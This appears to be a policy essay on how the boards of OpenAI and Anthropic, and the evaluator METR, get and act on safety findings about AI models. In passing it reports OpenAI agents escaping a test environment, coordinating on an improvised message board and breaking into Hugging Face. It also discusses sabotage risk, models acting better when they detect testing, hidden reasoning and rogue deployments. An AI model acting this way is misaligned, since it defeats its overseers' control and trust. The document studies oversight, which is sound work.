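OpenAI has since changed its board and its structure. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit kept control, including the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed, on certain conditions, not to object. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so these officials fill much of the role that shareholders have under the *Caremark* rule.

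The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes several conditions about the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. The committee oversees how safely OpenAI develops and deploys models, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions in this area. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. When the corporation's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

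The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. He may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and he has a right to everything that board regularly receives, plus any additional material it is given about AI safety.

That right covers only information that reaches the corporation's board, and the problem in 2022 was that information did not reach the board at all. If management doesn't tell the corporation's directors about an unapproved test, Kolter would not learn of it through this right. The committee would have to rely on its broader authority to review safety practices, and would need to know enough to ask.

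Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to the trial transcript cited by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. He said the committee's requests for more data before the final review had also delayed models many other times, and he reported no pushback from the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has, though nobody has said publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it had found.

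The same coalition is less impressed by the committee's resources, because its members are part-time directors and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so it would be unfair to read this as denying the committee's role, but the description is odd given that the committee can stop a release.

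The overlap between the two boards is another problem. As of early September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Two directors who joined both boards that summer run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who serves only on the nonprofit's board.

On 9 September, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. If he stays off the corporation's board, his appointment fills that place. It also gives the committee a second member with the technical background to question a safety finding. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing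 control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by its "externally verifiable behavior and results" and not to treat his joining as an endorsement.

### What the attorneys general may know

The two attorneys general have negotiated terms that let them learn much more about OpenAI's governance than about its models. The California agreement gives the following rights.

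| Recipient | What it may learn | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | How OpenAI develops and deploys models safely | Require safeguards or halt a release |
| The committee's chair | Whatever the corporation's board regularly receives, and anything else given to that board on AI safety | Observe all meetings of that board and its committees |
| Attorney general | The contract giving the committee its approval right, and any material amendment | Take disputes to a San Francisco court |
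| Attorney general | Material changes to the committee's authority, in advance | Take disputes to a San Francisco court |
| Attorney general | A change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of the nonprofit's rights, with at least 21 days' notice | Hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense |

Delaware's terms are largely the same. Its attorney general also receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

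The California agreement does not require OpenAI to send the attorney general any safety findings. If the committee halted a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, the agreement would not require anyone to tell the state. OpenAI would have to give notice if it planned to take away the committee's power to halt models, but not when the committee used that power.

Officials could still learn of a finding by asking. Senior staff of the corporation must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, which is not the committee responsible for safety, must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" for these meetings. That wording is broad enough to cover a safety review if the officials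 put one on the agenda. Not For Private Gain noted that nothing about the timing or content of the meetings is public.

### Can directors rely on what management tells them?

Toner has argued bluntly against relying on boards. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports her saying that the chief executive is a director's "main source of information about the company", and that a board that cannot trust the chief executive's word is in an impossible position. One objection is that directors can dismiss a chief executive who misleads them, which should give the chief executive a strong reason to be candid.

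OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days to what Fortune (2023) called a more favourable board, with Bret Taylor as chair and Larry Summers as a new member. Adam D'Angelo was the only previous director sure of keeping a seat, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not enforce their decision once executives and employees sided with him.

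How the directors got their information made this worse. Much of their evidence came from Murati and from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, many backed by screenshots from Murati. By Mowshowitz's account, the board kept quiet about its reasons largely to protect Murati as a source. It did not explain them even to Murati, who then turned against the decision. Directors who learn of a problem through a private complaint may know enough to act but be unable to justify their decision to the staff. A routine written report to the board from the safety reviewers would have been easier to cite.

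Mowshowitz concluded that Altman's old assurance that the board could fire him now means very little in practice. That may go too far, since the nonprofit can still remove the corporation's directors and a different board might prepare better. But the power to fire him is a poor way to get information, because directors have to discover that someone misled them before they can punish that person, and most findings don't justify a fight over who runs the company.

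Threatening to withhold approval demands less of committee members than threatening to resign, and is probably more useful. A company that wants to release a model has a strong reason to answer the committee's questions before the planned date. Kolter's testimony is consistent with this. The committee asked for data and the release was delayed, without anyone having to resign. The method depends on management needing the committee's consent, so it works much less well for models that the company is still testing or using only internally.

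In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's chronology shows several earlier chances to tell the board. The AI agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

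None of these decisions was a release, and it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of them before the attack. The staff may not have thought they had a finding to report, since they had noticed the message board without understanding what it meant. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

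## What does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust learn, and what can it do?

Anthropic's directors, like OpenAI's, depend on the executives they supervise for most of what they know about a model. Anthropic has tried to make its board more independent by having the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose most of the directors. The Trust also receives safety findings itself.

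### Who the trustees are and whom they appoint

Like OpenAI's commercial arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' profits, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But in an ordinary public benefit corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can replace any who too often put the public's interests ahead of profits.

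The Trust is meant to remove that pressure. Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone to hold. It carries no right to profits and no vote on most matters, but it lets the Trust elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

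The board now has seven seats, and the Trust chooses who fills four of them. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the Trust's majority to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the director Jay Kreps resigned in May and that the Trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He can break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so while the seat was empty, the Trust's directors could lose a vote even if all three opposed management.

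Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. According to Anthropic, Shah praised Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs when the Trust appointed him. Cuéllar is no longer listed as a trustee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may need help to judge whether a technical finding is sound.

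### How a Risk Report reaches the Trust

The sequence appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest published version, which took effect on 8 July.

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing models.
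4. They "promptly" share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Trust.
5. If there is an external review, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

The policy does not define "promptly". Under the policy, trustees also read the report before external reviewers comment on it, so trustees who aren't specialists first see it without an independent opinion. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review first, and may later require this.

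The internal feedback may be the most useful thing the trustees receive. If a staff member thought a test was badly designed and the executives approved the report anyway, the trustees can read the objection and ask about it. The public doesn't receive this feedback. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's directors in 2022 had nothing similar against which to check what Altman told them about GPT-4's approvals.

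Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. These briefings may be more valuable than the finished report because they can reach the trustees before a decision. But the policy sets no schedule for them and leaves their content largely to the company.

### When the Trust can say no

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine *Bilanz*'s German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees have a direct veto in one situation.

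Suppose Heron's developer followed Anthropic's rules and concluded that AI models in general now posed a high risk of catastrophe. Two rivals already sell models as dangerous as Heron, with weaker filters. The executives argue that keeping Heron off the market would make the world hardly any safer and might leave the least careful companies in the lead. Anthropic calls this kind of argument a marginal risk analysis. If the analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

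The report they judge must then also compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

A veto makes sense here because every developer can make the same argument about the others, and all of them can then release models that none would defend on the models' own merits. A company also has an obvious commercial reason to find the argument convincing.

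The weakness is in the condition that triggers approval. Williams and Freund, summarising version 3.0, wrote that approval is needed when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk. The wording in version 3.4 is narrower, and the policy names nobody outside management to judge whether the argument about marginal risk played a major role. If the executives find that the risk is low in absolute terms, they can make the decision themselves and need only notify the Trust. This is a reason for the trustees to look hardest at the reports they are not asked to approve.

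### Outside reviews and redactions

The Trust gained more influence over external review on 29 April 2026, when version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect. The Trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026).

The requested review can cover the whole report or particular sections, and can be public or private. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic or the Trust makes that second choice. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it needs the Trust's consent and only has to consult the board. If Anthropic treated METR's review of the August 2026 report as an external review under this policy, the trustees should have approved METR beforehand.

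The right to call in specialists may matter more than the veto for trustees without technical training. If they are uneasy about a biology test, they can ask for someone able to find a flaw in it, even if they couldn't find it themselves.

The Trust can also trigger an external review by finding that a report is too heavily redacted. Anthropic must arrange a full external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide alone that a report meets this definition.

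Only Anthropic, not the trustees, can declare a model highly capable. But Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so an objection from the Trust to the redactions would now probably be enough to require a full review. The objection would not restore the redacted text, and the policy gives the trustees no power to restore or publish it themselves.

### What the Trust received in 2025

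Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used two kinds of document in place of the Risk Report. In a Capability Report, Anthropic argued that a model was still safely below a dangerous level of ability. If it could not make that case, it had to treat the model as above that level and then argue in a Safeguards Report that the stronger protections were good enough.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and then told the Trust, as they do now. But if they decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Trust "before moving forward".

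| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents for the Trust | Capability or Safeguards Report, internal feedback, any external feedback | Risk Report, internal feedback |
| Occasion | A decision to go ahead after a full assessment of a model | Approval of a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months |
| Timing | After the decision but before the company acts on it | "Promptly" after the decision |
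| Regular briefings | Not required | Required |
| Trust's approval | Not required | Required if marginal risk plays a major role |
| External review | No stated role for the Trust | The Trust can request one and must approve the reviewers |

The timing matters most for a model finished between two Risk Reports. Suppose Heron's developer publishes a Risk Report in February and finishes Heron in March. Under the 2025 rules, if Heron differed enough from earlier models to need a full assessment, the trustees would receive its Capability Report before customers could use it. Under the 2026 rules, the company could release Heron in March and might not send the trustees another Risk Report until August.

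They would probably hear about Heron sooner, from a briefing or from the system card. If Heron were significantly more capable than any model whose risks the company had already analysed publicly, the company would also have to publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require anyone to send that analysis to the Trust first. For models used only internally, the next Risk Report must discuss whether decisions made since the previous report still seem reasonable.

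The 2025 arrangement was weaker than it sounds, because it set no minimum time between notice and release. An email to the trustees an hour beforehand would have complied, and they could not have blocked the release. A footnote also let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival's recklessness made Anthropic's own contribution to the danger small. That footnote was attached to the rule on changing the policy, which required the board's approval but only consultation with the Trust. The trustees are clearly in a stronger position now on decisions that rest on rivals' behaviour, but probably in a weaker one on ordinary releases, because they have lost their one guaranteed chance to object before a release.

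Version 2.2 requires executives to pass on external feedback to the Trust, among other things, while version 3.4 mentions only internal feedback. This may be loose drafting, but if a trusted outsider privately told Anthropic that a draft was wrong, the current wording would not require executives to show the trustees that comment.

### Suspected breaches go to the board

A finding is less reliable if the company did not follow its own procedure in reaching it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk.

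Under version 3.4, staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among recipients that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic must investigate promptly and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

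The 2025 policy promised the board regular updates on "substantial cases" and overall trends. The new rule is better because the directors would at least learn that someone had complained, even if a manager who wanted to hide the complaint decided it was unfounded.

The policy does not list the Trust as a recipient of these updates. Directors whom the Trust appointed will see the updates, but the policy does not require those directors to tell the trustees, who are different people. So the trustees could read a Risk Report without knowing that an employee had reported a problem with the tests behind it.

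The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell allegedly had no such committee. Narasimhan runs a company that sponsors clinical trials, so he should be familiar with safety monitoring from the sponsor's side.

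### Who can overrule the Trust?

The best-known criticism of the Trust comes from the blog AI Lab Watch, which argued that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic's stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and the company had not published the details. The blog concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) later described a paper that found that a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust but still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

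The Trust can still be useful day to day even though stockholders have the power to abolish it. To do so, they would have to organise a large majority and explain why they were removing a safeguard that the company advertises. Until then, the trustees could keep choosing directors and asking for reviews. But trustees who know that a serious confrontation could end the Trust may avoid one, and outsiders would not see that this had happened.

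The company's certificate of incorporation, as amended in September 2026, answers part of the criticism. loops found no provision in it that lets other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares requires the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent must therefore be elsewhere, presumably in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public when loops wrote in October, and neither was a separate voting agreement that may limit whom the Trust can appoint. The certificate also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that its directors can try to stop them.

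Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body whose members are insulated from financial interest in the company. Its securities filing also allows for the Trust's stock to disappear one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by KSL. The directors would still be bound by the company's public benefit purpose. It is reasonable to want to be able to repair an experimental institution, but that doesn't address the complaint that the people who can change the Trust may be the ones it is supposed to restrain.

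The filing strengthened that complaint. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 26 October for its sale of shares to the public, confirmed that the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the authorised board. Anthropic also gave a single "Class F" share to a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that stockholders in general decide, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders get a further class of stock with votes on "certain limited matters".

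Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. If so, the critics were partly wrong about who could overrule the Trust. Outside investors, with 49.9% of the general vote, cannot outvote the founders on these matters. But Amodei is a founder and one of the two people who approve every Risk Report. In a dispute over whether a model is safe, the trustees might have to oppose an executive who could help overrule them.

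Employees' part in the vote offers some protection. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so some of the people voting would know what the dispute was about, unlike ordinary shareholders. But many employees presumably own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, so they might not side with the trustees.

### Has the Trust acted on a finding?

The Trust is not publicly known to have used a safety finding to change what Anthropic did. Nobody has reported that it refused to approve a Risk Report, demanded an external review, said a public version was too heavily redacted, or replaced a director because of something it read.

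This is weak evidence that the Trust is passive. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports only in February 2026, when it also gave the Trust the power to approve some of them, and the Trust could not request outside reviews until the end of April. An objection that persuaded the executives in private would also leave no public trace. The empty board seat is stronger evidence. Appointing directors is the Trust's oldest and strongest power, yet the Trust left one of the four seats it fills vacant for at least four months while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

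The trustees have somewhere to object publicly. Anthropic (2026) has begun publishing an annual Public Benefit Report on how well it serves its stated purpose, and the 2026 edition ends with a commentary from the Trust.

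## On what terms do outside evaluators read private findings?

The outside reviewers whom the Trust must approve see private findings under a contract. The developer agrees to show them material the public won't see, the reviewers agree to keep it confidential, and the contract specifies who may redact what they write.

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, worked under several sets of terms between October 2025 and November 2026, and the terms did not steadily improve.

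### Reading the full report in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from two models already in use, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, was very low. On 20 August it gave a small team at METR the full draft, with its proposed cuts and replacement text.

According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also received a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

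METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Another was that there was no known reason for the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look more innocent than it was. METR has not published the answers.

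A company could fill in such a form carelessly or dishonestly, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is a weak check on a large company, though employees who know an outsider may question them have some reason to be careful.

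METR's follow-up questions exposed one mistake. Anthropic had first said that training put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning instead of abandoning it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. But METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training one model than another.

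METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR thought such reasoning was unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic fixed many of the issues in the meantime. The public learns that the longer list existed but can't read it.

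METR commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions and found them reasonable. It considered how much the company had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced commercial and public interests fairly, and whether any of them mattered to a disagreement. But it recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden material on how far Opus 4 differed from an earlier model, because METR's conclusion relied on it. Anthropic added a note that it had given METR an estimate of the difference in computation, and some details about Opus 4.1, but kept the estimate secret.

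Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because the two organisations had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. METR says there was an "informal understanding" that the review was only to prevent leaks, and that Anthropic made no changes. METR had not reached an unwelcome conclusion, but an informal understanding is a weak safeguard for a reviewer who has.

### How METR keeps secrets

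Developers hand over this material partly because METR has strict rules for handling it. According to METR, as of February 2026 it sorted information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to a single project. When a developer gave it access to an unreleased model, METR assigned an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff used even when everyone in the conversation knew which model it was. Only the researchers working on the evaluation could see the model's outputs.

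METR's rules also cover conversation. Staff should not use non-public information to comment on a developer. They may say that METR measured higher performance in one company's model than in another's, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a given ability. METR warns them that betting on a public prediction market can reveal information, as can even confirming that METR lacks access to something. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

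These rules are sensible for people who handle trade secrets. They also mean that a METR researcher who sees something alarming in an unreleased model can't warn other scientists, or even most colleagues. The published review is almost the only way to make the warning public, so it matters a great deal who controls the text.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 review and an unused veto

In March 2026, METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was less satisfied with the argument than it had been in 2025, and considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

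METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence for a review written after a release, but nobody could have used them to decide whether to release the model.

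The access was similar to that of the previous year. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) says that for the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This time METR published two reviews, one of the original report it received on 11 February and one of a revised version dated 3 March. Readers could therefore see METR's objections to the original text, which they could not do with the 2025 review. METR did the same in May when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research (METR, 2026).

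METR had narrower access for the review it published on 20 October 2026, and Anthropic had more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication.

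Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments and say they did not change any conclusions during the publication review. A week later, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presented METR as questioning the Risk Report's methodology, so the veto evidently did not keep criticism out.

Still, an unused veto is hard to interpret. A reviewer who knows about the veto may soften a draft before the company sees it. And if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have learned that METR had written a review, so the reviews published under such terms may not be typical of those METR writes.

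### Four companies and a silent exit

Between these two reviews, METR produced its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered several companies at once and looked at the risk from the models each was using internally rather than from any one release. METR took legal advice on the agreements from the law firm Neal & Leroy, which later announced that it had helped structure and negotiate them (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

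METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and supervised them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

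METR examined whether the companies' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

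The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made small edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. It was also better than Anthropic's arrangement for the misalignment review seven months later.

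Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, the pilot's terms let it withdraw without METR telling anyone it had taken part. A company could therefore have read its private report, disliked it and withdrawn, keeping both the finding and its participation secret. A drug company, by contrast, must report serious, unexpected reactions to its drug even if it rejects its monitoring committee's advice.

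Readers of the report can't tell whether any company left. METR could have begun with four companies or with six, so a developer missing from the report may have taken part. The companies' freedom to leave also gave METR a reason to avoid upsetting them, since losing one of the four would have made the report much less useful.

METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one example. METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and the report mentions redactions only where METR thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of interesting supporting details that did not meet that standard. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it sometimes left out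 unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant.

METR describes leaving out unflattering claims that it could not defend. A careful researcher would do this with any claim, but if flattering claims did not face the same test, the report will make the companies look slightly better than they are, even if every sentence in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

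### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace.

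According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

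| Engagement | What METR could see | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Claude Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | METR published reviews of both the original and the revised report |
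| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Companies approved disclosures and could leave silently, but could not block the report |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Employee-like access, from October 2026 | Internal tools and conversations with staff | No veto; redaction only in preset categories |

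The new access changes what a reviewer can discover and publish. In 2025, METR had to work out which questions to ask, and Anthropic chose how to answer them. A reviewer who uses the company's tools every day may come across a problem that nobody thought to include in a report.

The narrow categories did not apply to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A category such as "model architectures" could also be wide in practice, because the details that explain why a model is unusually capable are often the ones a company most wants to hide.

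Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By the company's account, the accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring a consultancy, showing it a summary and forbidding it to publish anything. The terms that METR negotiated therefore matter more than the pledge itself.

METR is one of three evaluators that Anthropic named in October, along with Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, responded to the METR arrangement by saying that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

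### Can an invited guest be blunt?

A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. The writer SE Gyges pressed this objection after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

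Gyges also thinks that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives have similar doubts about the existing evaluators.

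METR has fairly strong financial independence from AI companies. It takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

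Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash. METR spends some free tokens on testing the donor's own model, which seems harmless because the company is in effect paying for its own examination. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, where they are a subsidy it would have to replace if it fell out with the donor. Gyges also claims that $10 million reached METR through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that this was always the intention but concedes that there is no proof.

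METR refuses the companies' money but still needs their cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and all concerned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can test a closed model after its release without the company's help, but it needs the company's permission to read a private risk assessment.

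METR replies that it discloses redactions when they matter to its findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods as well as their verdicts. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could make up their own minds about the difficult scientific questions.

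This answer works well when a report contains its evidence, but much less well when the company has removed most of the important evidence. Readers then know that something is missing but can't tell whether the evaluator interpreted it too kindly.

METR is weakest on personal ties. Its stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain. One case drew attention in September 2026, just after Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He is married to a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That leaves open whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment during the investigation.

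AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to judging its models. That is probably true, so stricter rules on personal ties would exclude some of the most capable reviewers. An Anthropic employee who moves to METR knows where to look for problems, but may also have to question former colleagues.

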